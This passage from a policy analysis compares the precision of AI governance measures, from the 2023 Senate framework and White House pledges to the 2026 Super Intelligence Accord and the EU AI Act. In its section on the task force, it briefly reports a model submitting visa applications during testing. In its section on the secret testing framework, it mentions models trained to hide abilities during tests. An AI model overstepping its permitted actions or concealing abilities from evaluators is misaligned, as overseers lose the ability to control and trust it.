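| Whom it covers | Companies using AI in high-risk ways (½) | Companies making or using advanced or high-risk AI (½) | Developers of general-purpose or high-risk models (½) |
| What they must do | Tell consumers, assess high-risk systems (1) | Get a licence, on unstated conditions, and fit emergency brakes (½) | Register and run four named programmes (1) |
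| Above what threshold | "High-risk", with a few examples (½) | The most advanced models, but no level (½) | GPT-4 as an example, but no measure (½) |
| Who checks | Existing agencies, not named (½) | An independent agency and existing regulators (1) | An independent oversight body (1) |
| What follows a breach | Agency enforcement, no penalty stated (½) | No release without a licence, no penalty stated (½) | Agency enforcement and lawsuits, no amounts (½) |
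| By what date | Missing (0) | Missing (0) | Missing (0) |
| Total out of 6 | 3 | 3 | 3½ |

The framework was stricter than Altman's spoken answers on one point that mattered to OpenAI, although it did not score higher. Altman had wanted licences for future models only, but the senators gave GPT-4, which OpenAI was already selling, as an example of a model whose developer would have to register.

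The order of events suggests that the May testimony had some influence. In his opening remarks that day, Blumenthal listed testing, disclosure, access for researchers, limits on use and legal liability, but he didn't mention licences. Altman then proposed them, and licensing became the first item in the framework. Altman was not the only possible source, since Graham made the nuclear comparison himself, and the third witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, wanted a safety review like the one for new drugs.

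IBM's requests fared worse, even though they were clear. Montgomery opposed private lawsuits, but the framework allowed them. She asked for federal law to override state law, but the framework suggested letting state attorneys general share in enforcement. Hawley had already told the witnesses in May that he might prefer to "let people sue you". The senators seem to have used the companies' answers where they already agreed with them and ignored the rest, so the answers probably didn't change anyone's mind.

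Smith gave the framework the warmest corporate response at the September hearing, calling it "a very strong and positive step in the right direction". He said it didn't try to answer every question, "by design". William Dally, chief scientist at Nvidia, which makes the chips most AI developers use, was more guarded. He accepted that high-risk sectors could need stricter licensing "when necessary", but he called uncontrollable general AI "science fiction" and said no country or company controlled a chokepoint in AI development. Nvidia had a direct commercial reason to make that last argument, because the framework proposed limits on exporting AI hardware to China and other adversaries.

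People agreed much more easily on general statements. The law professor Woodrow Hartzog warned the same hearing that audits, assessments and ethical principles were only "half measures", and Hirono asked what the term meant. Smith replied that somebody would have to define it, but that "I bet we can all agree that half measures are not good enough." The next day, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer asked a closed meeting, mostly of technology executives, whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI. The Brennan Center's *Senate AI Hearings Highlight Increased Need for Regulation* reports that everyone raised a hand, but describes the shape of that regulation as still "elusive". The question was broad enough that companies that wanted licences and companies that wanted labels on chatbots could both honestly answer yes.

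### From framework to bill

Blumenthal hoped to have a "detailed legislative proposal" ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), but the year ended without a licensing bill from the two senators. In September, Kennedy had said Congress was "not nearly ready" to write a well-designed bill and would probably take "baby steps". Two other proposals needed neither a new agency nor a definition of a dangerous model. Kennedy and Brian Schatz of Hawaii had a bill requiring companies to tell consumers when a machine had generated content and who owned the machine. On the day of the hearing, Hawley joined Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota and others in introducing a ban on deceptive AI-generated content in elections.

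Blumenthal told the May hearing that Congress could create ten new agencies, but companies would "run circles around them" unless the agencies had money and scientific expertise. Hawley doubted the idea of a new agency because he thought agencies usually end up serving the industries they regulate. So one of the framework's two sponsors had serious reservations about its main provision before they wrote it, and more detail from OpenAI about test scores would not have resolved them.

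In September 2025 the two senators introduced a much more precise bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a testing programme run by the Department of Energy. The department would have 90 days to set the programme up, and a developer that released a model without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day. The bill specifies all six details, but it is weaker than a licence in one respect, because developers would not have to pass the tests. It also came more than two years after the written questions, and Altman's and Montgomery's answers to those questions contained neither the threshold nor the fine.

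### Altman's change of position

By May 2025, Altman opposed requiring approval before release. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on May 8, the chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, asked him how harmful it would be for the United States to follow the European Union into a heavy-handed system of prior approval. Altman said it would be "disastrous". The question was leading, and Altman still said he wanted some sensible rules, provided they didn't slow American companies down. But a licence is a form of prior approval, and licensing had been his first recommendation to Kennedy two years earlier.

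OpenAI's main stated reason was competition with China. In March 2025 it had urged the White House to set up a voluntary partnership with AI developers, arguing that the country would lose its lead under heavy regulation. Altman had raised the same concern in 2023, when he told Welch that an agency might slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". He still asked for licences then, apparently because he thought they were worth the risk.

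Altman may have learned something between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI had released several more capable models without a catastrophe, which is some evidence that developers could manage the risks without a licence. Chinese developers had become stronger competitors. But Altman had asked for licences because of future models, and by 2025 models were considerably more capable than GPT-4, so by his original reasoning the case for licensing should have become stronger.

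Politics had changed too. In September 2023 Blumenthal said "make no mistake, there will be regulation", and a company that believed him had good reason to help shape it. By May 2025 President Trump had revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, and the senator chairing the hearing opposed prior approval. A company that supported licences only because it expected a law would have stopped supporting them around then. The timing fits this explanation better than it fits a change of mind about the technology, although the evidence is circumstantial.

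The reversal also shows that a public answer can commit a company to very little. Altman gave his under oath, on camera and in response to direct questions, which is about as formal as Congress can make it. He then contradicted it before another Senate committee without any legal or procedural consequence. OpenAI has since returned to supporting mandatory federal rules, but the testing centre in its 2026 blueprint could not block a release, so it falls short of the licence Altman had supported.

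### Lobbying and private positions

While these positions were changing, many more organisations began to lobby on AI. OpenSecrets, a research group that compiles federal lobbying reports, counted 158 in 2022, about 450 in 2023 and 648 in 2024. OpenAI's lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. OpenAI spent $890,000 in the last quarter of 2025, an annual rate of about $3.6 million, which is about twice its 2024 total.

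These figures show that interest grew quickly, but they are weak evidence about licensing. A hospital group that mentioned AI once counts as much as a frontier developer. Federal reports also omit which side a lobbyist took, so the growth would look the same whether the companies lobbied for or against licences.

*Time* reported in April 2024 that technology companies sounded cooperative in public but often argued for voluntary or very permissive rules in closed meetings with congressional offices. Its sources had attended those meetings or knew about them, but most were anonymous, so readers can't compare a particular company's private position with its public one. Staff who favour a bill may also mistake a technical objection for opposition. Still, the report is consistent with Bloomberg's account of IBM and Microsoft seeking softer terms in Brussels in 2023 while supporting regulation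 in Washington.

### Research on industry influence

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests at the public's expense. The experts worried mostly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put too much weight on some goals. Agenda-setting, which means influencing the issues and options that policymakers consider, came up in 15 of the interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information in nine.

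Altman's testimony looks partly like agenda-setting. He raised licensing in his opening statement and several senators returned to it, although Durbin and Marcus were the first to discuss a new agency. The interviews can't show that agenda-setting works, because they record only how often experts mentioned a channel. A visible but ineffective tactic could rank above a less visible one that changes bills. The sample is also small, at seventeen people, and experts who read the same news and know each other will tend to give similar answers.

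Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, used news reports instead of interviews. They coded 100 articles and identified 27 mechanisms by which industry can influence AI regulation. This approach has the advantage of starting from reported events, and the longer list gives later researchers more to look for. But the method depends on what journalists discovered and thought worth publishing, and they are more likely to report a chief executive's reversal before the Senate than a phone call that removes a penalty from a draft. An article about an attempt to influence a rule also doesn't necessarily show that the rule changed.

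For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues collected 13,698 public comments sent to ten federal agencies in 40 AI-related consultations. They removed short, duplicate and unreadable submissions, which left 2,664, and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. If companies were overwhelming regulators with technical evidence, business comments should have contained the most citations.

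Comments from businesses cited fewer sources than those from any other kind of organisation. At equal length, comments from government bodies, universities, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the business rate, which suggests that companies may leave the legal argument to the associations that represent them. All kinds of organisation commonly cited their own work, but only 38 commenters, including universities, civil society groups and companies, accounted for 55% of these citations.

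Tran and colleagues concluded that public comments alone are probably not how companies gain an information advantage, which seems right. They also suggested that businesses' thin citations conflict with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy, but the data for this are less convincing, because a developer can describe its own test results at length without citing anything. The business category also includes every kind of company that commented, so it reveals little about OpenAI or Microsoft in particular. Many of the consultations have not led to a regulation, which makes influence hard to measure, and the researchers did not record which policies each comment supported. Citation counts also don't measure how specific a proposal is, since a company could provide all six details without citing a source, or cite fifty papers without naming a threshold.

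## The White House pledges of 2023 and 2026

On July 21, 2023, a month after Altman sent his written answers to the Senate, President Biden announced that seven AI companies had made eight promises about safety, security and public trust. On September 29, 2026, six companies made four promises to President Trump. Both sets of promises were voluntary and carried no penalty. The Biden administration turned parts of the 2023 pledges into legal reporting duties about three months later. The Trump administration met the companies again after about two months and agreed on dates with them.

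### The eight commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the three-page White House text they agreed to, mixes firm promises with very soft ones.

The seventh commitment has the loosest wording. In it, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". The same sentence adds safety research, privacy and the protection of children, with no detail on what any of these would involve. A company could claim to have kept its word whether it hired one privacy engineer or a hundred. The third commitment, on model weights, has the tightest wording, which includes "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it". An inspector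 could check that using a staff list and a file access log, but the text did not provide for an inspector.

The promises were also narrower than they sounded. Where a commitment mentioned particular models, the July version covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and its examples of that frontier included GPT-4 and Claude 2, so it covered no model on the market on the day of the announcement. Altman had also limited his licensing proposal to future models. A company that never caught up with GPT-4 could sign all eight commitments and have to do very little under several of them. When the second group joined, the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the company's own best one, so these commitments could apply to smaller developers too.

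The White House and the companies both presented the pledges as an interim measure. The White House called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies said they intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. At the September signing, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the administration as moving "urgently on regulatory action" in the meantime. In the Center for a New American Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Paul Scharre of the Washington think tank called the pledges a valuable first step but said they had to lead to binding regulation.

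### How well the companies kept them

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They gave each of the 16 companies a point only if documents the company had itself published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team then settled the disagreements.

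The average company scored 52%, although the figure is given as 53% or 54% elsewhere in the same paper. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. The seven original companies averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Both groups had had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspected that the first group's ordinary business was already closer to what it had promised. If so, a high score may be weak evidence that the promise had an effect, since OpenAI might have done most of the same things without making one.

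The table gives the average score for each commitment, with a judgement of how tightly the White House worded it.

| Commitment | Wording | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test models for dangerous abilities, with outside experts | Medium: names the risks, but not how much testing | 35% |
| 2. Share information about risks with companies and governments | Loose: "work toward" sharing | 53% |
| 3. Protect unreleased model weights | Tight: lists three security measures | 17% |
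| 4. Reward outsiders who report flaws | Tight: names two ways to do it | 34% |
| 5. Help users recognise AI-generated sound and images | Medium: names methods, but no standard | 92% |
| 6. Publish reports on new models | Tight: lists the contents | 64% |
| 7. Prioritise research on risks to society | Loose: "commit generally" | 55% |
| 8. Use AI to help with society's greatest challenges | Loose: "support" research and education | 35% |

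Weight security had the lowest score, 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies receiving no points. One of the paper's tables shows 23% because it gives Palantir full marks, although the text lists Palantir among the companies with no points.

The three tight commitments average 38%, while the three loose ones average 48%. The watermarking commitment, number 5, could also count as tight. Its 92% score is inflated because companies that make no images or sound received the points automatically, but the eight companies that do make them still averaged 84%. Including that figure raises the tight group's average to 50%, about level with the loose group. Eight commitments are too few for a proper test, and another reader might sort them differently, but these scores give no reason to think that precise wording alone made companies more likely to keep their promises.

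The scoring method somewhat lowered the scores for the tight promises. Under the fourth commitment, a company could either set up a bounty scheme for flaws in its AI systems or add those systems to an existing scheme. Wang and colleagues made each option a separate indicator, so a company that kept its promise by doing one could score only 50%. Eight of the 16 companies did at least one, and counting either as enough would raise the average for this commitment from 34% to 50%. The tight group would then average 44%, still below the loose group's average.

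The scoring method made it easy to do well on vague pledges. Nobody had defined "protecting children", so the researchers gave a point for any constructive step that met a minimum standard. Meta earned the point by working with two child-safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation on its platforms.

The sixth commitment allows a fairer comparison because the items it lists for companies' reports are about equally precise. All 16 companies described what their main model could do, and all except Apple said what people should not use it for. Only five published safety evaluations, and only five published the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A description of a model's abilities helps sell it, and a list of forbidden uses helps shift blame onto customers who ignore it, but a safety evaluation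 may embarrass the company. The companies' interests therefore seem to be a better explanation than the wording for which promises they kept.

Precise wording did help people judge whether a company had kept a promise. The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of the combinations. Wang and colleagues called this substantial, but with yes-or-no scores and an average near 50%, two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. The researchers named ambiguity in the commitments as a main source of disagreement, and found all four indicators from the seventh commitment especially hard to judge. The 55% score on that commitment is therefore much less informative than the 17% score on weight security.

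Only the sixth commitment obliged companies to publish anything, so a zero on any of the others means that the researchers found no public evidence, and the company may still have done the work. A careful company has good reason to keep its security measures private. Anthropic missed a point because it described tools for managing access in its policy but did not specifically say that it restricted access to the weights. Some companies with no points hardly developed models and had few weights to protect. But secrecy only partly excuses low scores, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to earn two of the three points.

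Disclosure can also make a company look better than it is. A written policy earned the point even if employees did not follow it, and the researchers could not check this from outside. The companies' own progress reports were no more reliable. Meta claimed to have met the commitment on sharing information by publishing documents about its models, but the researchers counted only information shared beyond what was already public. Salesforce took credit for a bug bounty programme without saying that the programme covered its AI systems.

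Wang and colleagues recommended that governments writing future pledges state what evidence would show that a company had kept each promise, fit the promises to each company's role instead of giving a chip maker and a model developer the same list, and require public reports, perhaps six months after signing. Public reports would probably have done the most good in 2023. If a company has only promised to "invest" in weight security, it can stay silent about what it has done. A fixed reporting date would require it to act, admit that it had done nothing, or lie.

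### What Executive Order 14110 made compulsory

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. A president cannot create new legal powers by executive order, so this one relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. Biden directed the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing or intending to develop a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³. Companies had to report their training plans, who owned and held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and how the models had performed in red-team tests, in which experts probe a model for dangerous behaviour.

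The order therefore covered much the same ground as the first and third commitments, but it made only reporting compulsory. A company did not have to pass a test, and it could have met the duty on the security of model weights by truthfully describing poor security. This is close to the process regulation that Casper and colleagues recommended. The order also sensibly addressed the risk of fixing a number too early by letting the Commerce Department revise both thresholds without going back to Congress. The main threshold was above the estimated training compute of every model released by then, so at first the reporting duty mostly covered companies' plans.

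Officials supplied both thresholds, the name of the department that would receive reports, and the deadline, none of which were in the companies' pledges. They may have consulted the companies privately, but on the public record the order shows that a government can turn a vague promise into a fairly exact duty without first getting the company to be exact. To do this, the government needed a suitable legal power and the will to use it.

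Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office, ending the reporting duty after about a year of operation. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly but had not finished it, so no separate rule kept the duty in force. The department's AI Safety Institute, which tested models by agreement with developers, survived and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The voluntary pledges also survived, as Wang and colleagues pointed out, because nobody withdrew them. These vague promises outlasted the precise reporting duty mainly because they constrained companies so little that a new president had no reason to oppose them.

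### The unpublished testing framework of 2026

Trump's administration later revived the idea of government testing. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that an executive order from early June 2026 asked AI companies to share previews of powerful new models before release. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), national security agencies would have up to 30 days with the models most capable of cyberattacks, but no authority to approve or block a release. Unlike the licence Altman proposed in 2023, the order let companies ignore bad test results or decline the tests.

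The order left the details to a framework due by August 1. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed large open questions, including how the review would work, what counted as a frontier model, and whether the arrangement was truly voluntary. The last doubt is reasonable because, even if no law requires a developer to agree, it may not feel free to refuse a request from the federal government, which buys AI services, awards defence contracts and decides which chips American companies may export.

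On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished the framework, but did not publish it. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and the thresholds for models were classified. The framework itself was not classified, yet the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The text was still unavailable on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

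Officials have a good reason to keep the benchmarks secret. Developers who knew the test questions could train a model to do well on them, or to hide an ability during the test. A foreign government could also learn from the questions which cyberattacks American officials fear most. Secret thresholds are harder to justify, because a developer cannot plan for a month's review unless it knows that its model qualifies, although officials could tell developers privately. None of these risks explains why the public could not know the starting date or the steps of the review.

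*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked for the framework to be published. Stan objected that the big companies had read the rules, while open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. This gives the big companies an advantage, but a limited one, because the arrangement is voluntary and a small developer surprised by a request could refuse it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic probably benefited more from being able to comment on the draft and ask for changes before anyone else knew what it contained.

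This arrangement is an unusual kind of vague commitment because the government has worked out at least some of the missing details but chosen not to share them. Outsiders are in much the same position as if the details did not exist. If a company released a powerful model without a preview, a legislator would not know whether the model was above the threshold, and so could not tell whether the company had broken its commitment. Secrecy also keeps people from judging the arrangement's value while they can still campaign for a law.

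### The Accord on Super Intelligence

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29, 2026. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, not just AI far beyond human ability, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed the accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as voluntary. Each company promised to adopt safety controls, have an internal team monitor safety, hire an external auditor, and have its board review compliance.

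Five of the Accord's six signatories had also signed the 2023 pledges, and SpaceX was new. Most of the eleven companies that signed only in 2023 do not train the most capable models. Microsoft and Amazon are the notable absences, because both were in the first group to sign in 2023 and both run large AI businesses. Microsoft also supported licences in 2023, which would have been a far heavier burden than the Accord. Its absence does not show that it has changed its mind, because a company can want a mandatory scheme and still stay out of a voluntary one. Industry-wide programmes had the strongest effect in Malhotra and colleagues' experiments, so the Accord should weaken demand for a law less than it would if Microsoft and Amazon had joined.

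The administration sent mixed signals about whether a law should follow. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them at the launch. However, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to give the Accord legal force. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, supported the Accord, citing its several layers of auditing and controls and the public's need to be confident that the technology works as intended.

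If the Accord is an alternative to a law, a company can sign it to try to forestall one. If it is instead the first draft of a law, a company gains by helping to write it, and any vagueness matters more because Congress or an agency may copy the text. The White House's 2023 document at least said that binding obligations should come next.

A new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, took charge of the follow-up, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In October it told AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and fix it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. The directive followed an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. Within days the task force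 formally adopted its charter and began work with a 120-day deadline that expires in early 2027 (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

The instruction on incidents was blunter than anything in the Accord. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quoted the warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The warning sounds like enforcement, but it doesn't name a fine or any other consequence. The requirement to report "rogue behaviour" "immediately" is also less useful than it sounds, because the term is undefined. Anthropic's June proposal gave companies longer but defined the incidents they had to report. Without a definition, each developer has to decide whether "rogue behaviour" covers, for example, a model that gets around a login page during a test. Developers will decide differently, and the most cautious one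 will have the worst public record because it will report the most incidents.

The incident also makes it harder to say why the task force acted on reporting less than two weeks after the Accord. Officials had just faced an embarrassment involving a government department, which was reason enough to want more control even if nobody had pointed out that the Accord lacked detail.

### The deadlines agreed in December

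The Accord set no dates for its four commitments. On December 3, 2026, task force members met the six companies and agreed on some dates, which the White House published that evening. The list below follows *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) and includes the main questions that each item leaves open.

| Deadline | What each company promised | What remains open |
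|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Its size and powers, and whether an existing team counts |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what they examine, when they finish and who sees the results |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How soon the controls must follow |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Who decides whether the minimum is high enough |
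| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | What happens if the meeting is late or finds a failure |

The dates are a real improvement. In November, a company without an auditor had broken no promise because it could say it was still looking, but if it has none on January 1, it will have missed a deadline that the White House published. The agreement is still "nonbinding", as Semafor put it in a report quoted by Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), but a company can now break parts of it by missing a deadline.

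The dates are in an odd order, because companies must hire auditors a month before they need any standards for the auditors to check. A board committee that meets by January 31 could be reviewing standards adopted the same week. It could confirm that the standards exist, but it would have almost no evidence about whether employees follow them or whether they work. The auditors may help write the standards, which would make use of their expertise but mean that they were auditing their own advice.

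The auditors' independence matters more than when they start. Each company will choose and presumably pay its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to upset the client. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress barred them from selling many other services to the public companies they audit and created a board to inspect their work. The December list includes no similar safeguards. Even an honest auditor may have little to report if the job is only to check whether a company follows its own standards, because a company can fully comply with weak ones.

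Scope could matter just as much. The list does not specify which models an auditor must examine, or whether the audit covers models that a company uses only internally. A developer could commission a thorough audit of an older public product and leave its most capable system unexamined. The 2023 pledges included at least an attempt to define which models they covered.

Some of the promises require little new effort from the companies best known for safety work. OpenAI's board has had a safety and security committee since 2024, and frontier developers already employ people to monitor their models. SpaceX and Nvidia may have more to set up. Nvidia earns most of its money from chips, but it has the same five tasks as OpenAI. Wang and colleagues had warned against uniform lists like this one because some of the 2023 commitments made little sense for some of the companies that signed them.

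The next table scores the three instruments on the six details, and the Accord both before and after the December meeting.

| Detail | 2023 pledges | Executive Order 14110 | Accord as signed | Accord with December dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Named companies (1) | Developers of models above the threshold (1) | Six named companies (1) | Six named companies (1) |
| What they must do | Eight promises, some exact (½) | Report on training, weights and tests (1) | Four promises in outline (½) | Five tasks, but the companies set the standards (½) |
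| Above what threshold | More powerful than the frontier, but no measure (½) | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biology (1) | Missing (0) | Missing (0) |
| Who checks | Missing (0) | The Commerce Department (1) | An auditor and a board committee, with no test of independence (½) | The same (½) |
| What follows a breach | Missing (0) | Left to the Defense Production Act (½) | Missing (0) | Missing (0) |
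| By what date | Start at once, but no deadlines (½) | 90 days to begin (1) | Missing (0) | December 31 and January 31 (1) |
| Total out of 6 | 2½ | 5½ | 2 | 3 |

Under the Accord, someone outside the company will look at its safety work, which is an important improvement on the 2023 pledges. The Accord is weaker on which models the promises cover. The December meeting added a full point for dates but did not settle the threshold, the penalty or the auditor's independence. Companies find these harder to concede than a date because each could lead to an unwelcome finding or make one expensive. The 2023 scores showed a similar pattern, with companies most willing to publish what suited them.

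Although the pledges carry no penalty, the Federal Trade Commission could try to act against a company that breaks one. American consumer-protection law forbids companies to deceive the public, and the commission has used it against companies that broke their own privacy promises. With a safety pledge, it would have to show that a claim was false or misleading and that it mattered to consumers. Investigators could disprove "We hired an external auditor by December 31" much more easily than "We monitor model safety," so precise wording could matter more to a prosecutor than it did to the companies that signed in 2023.

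The most immediate gap is that companies must announce only one of the five items, the roadmap. A company could form its team, choose its auditor, adopt its standards and convene its board without telling anyone outside the government, or it could do none of these and say nothing. Researchers who tried to score the Accord the way the 2023 pledges were scored might find clear evidence on only one item. The task force could easily fix this by asking each company, before the first deadline, to publish its auditor's name, the models under audit and the date of the first report.

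## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union passed a binding law on AI in 2024, so companies and campaigners there now argue mostly about what its general wording requires. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, in which national governments vote, later added a chapter on general-purpose AI models such as those behind ChatGPT. The chapter specifies which developers it covers and how large the fines can be, but it describes the required safety work in a few broad phrases. A code of practice gives most of the missing detail on how to comply. Developers can choose whether to sign the code, but they must comply with the law either way.

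### OpenAI's 2022 paper to EU officials

In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release, three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels. They worried that the Act would class general-purpose AI as "high-risk", a category with strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. A Commission source later complained that "OpenAI did not tell us what good regulation should look like." This account comes from *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), which *Time* published along with a seven-page paper that OpenAI had sent to officials in September 2022.

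OpenAI said policymakers had asked for the paper. If so, officials got specific proposals from a company well before Parliament settled its text, and most of them would have made the law lighter. The table compares OpenAI's requests with the Act as adopted in 2024.

| OpenAI's request in 2022 | The Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Don't treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default | Separate duties for general-purpose models; a system built on one is high-risk only if its use is |
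| Drop an amendment making a system high-risk if its text or images could pass for human work | No such rule; developers must mark AI-generated content instead |
| Exempt minor uses in education and hiring, such as drafting exam questions or job descriptions | An exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, unless the system profiles people |
| Allow quick safety updates without a lengthy official assessment first | No approval needed to release or update a general-purpose model; substantial changes to high-risk systems need a new assessment |

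OpenAI got most of what it wanted. Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 already left out the amendment on human-like output. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, who reviewed the paper for Perrigo, said, "They got what they asked for." But Microsoft and Google had lobbied for the same general approach, so the result might have been similar without OpenAI's paper. OpenAI avoided the strictest category but ended up with separate duties for general-purpose models, which the Commission's 2021 proposal did not contain.

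Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another digital rights group, summed up the paper as "trust us to self-regulate". OpenAI had described its safety measures at length and suggested that these measures should keep its products out of the high-risk category. Leufer objected that the company boasted about them but refused to let lawmakers make them a legal minimum.

The paper only partly contradicts Altman's request for licences eight months later. That request would not have covered existing models, and it came after ChatGPT had drawn far more attention to AI. Still, none of the changes that Perrigo described would have added a duty. The paper stayed private for nine months, so anyone judging OpenAI by its public statements would have missed its detailed position on the most important AI bill then under negotiation.

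### The proposal from France, Germany and Italy

By November 2023 negotiators were close to a deal, but they disagreed about rules for the most capable models, then called foundation models. France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper supporting "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", as Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023) reported. Developers would publish model cards, which describe what a model can do and where it fails. According to Euractiv (2023), there would be no sanctions at first. The obligation would therefore have been weak at first, since developers could have ignored a code without penalty.

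Two European developers, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, had pressed their governments for lighter rules. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued in public that the law should regulate AI products rather than the underlying models. The company also had good access to the French government through Cédric O, a former digital minister who was an adviser and shareholder. Mistral's argument resembled OpenAI's from 2022, but Mistral was also worried that heavy rules would hurt Europe's few competitors to American companies. The French and German governments already wanted a domestic AI industry, so it is hard to tell how much the lobbying changed their positions.

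Critics objected that nobody outside the companies would check whether they followed the codes, and on November 28 a group of AI experts sent the German government a letter of concern. In December negotiators agreed on binding duties with fines. The agreement kept codes, but as a way for developers to show that they comply with the law. The three governments may have influenced that choice, although the EU already used codes in other fields, such as online disinformation. The threshold for the strictest duties also suited these governments' companies, because Mistral and Aleph Alpha had probably not released any model large enough to reach it.

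The table shows scores for the governments' paper, the Act's rules for the most capable models, and those rules combined with the code of practice that followed in 2025.

| Detail | Three governments' paper | AI Act | Act with the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Developers of foundation models, loosely defined (½) | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (1) | The same (1) |
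| What they must do | Follow codes and publish model cards (½) | Four duties in general terms (½) | Ten commitments with detailed measures (1) |
| Above what threshold | Missing (0) | 10²⁵ operations (1) | The same (1) |
| Who checks | A possible governance body (½) | The Commission's AI Office (1) | The AI Office and outside evaluators (1) |
| What follows a breach | No sanctions at first (0) | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (1) | The same (1) |
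| By what date | Missing (0) | August 2025, with fines a year later (1) | The same (1) |
| Total out of 6 | 1½ | 5½ | 6 |

### What the Act requires

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires developers of models with systemic risk to test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and give the model and its physical infrastructure "an adequate level" of cybersecurity. A systemic risk is specific to the most capable models and could do widespread harm, for instance to public health or security. The Act presumes that a model carries such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the main threshold in Biden's executive order.

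A developer guided only by these four duties would not know how many tests to run, whether outsiders should run them, or what result should stop a release. But it would know who the regulator was and how large a fine it could face, which for a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion is up to €600 million. Lawmakers who were sincerely uncertain about the technology would write roughly this kind of law, with vague technical duties and specific enforcement rules.

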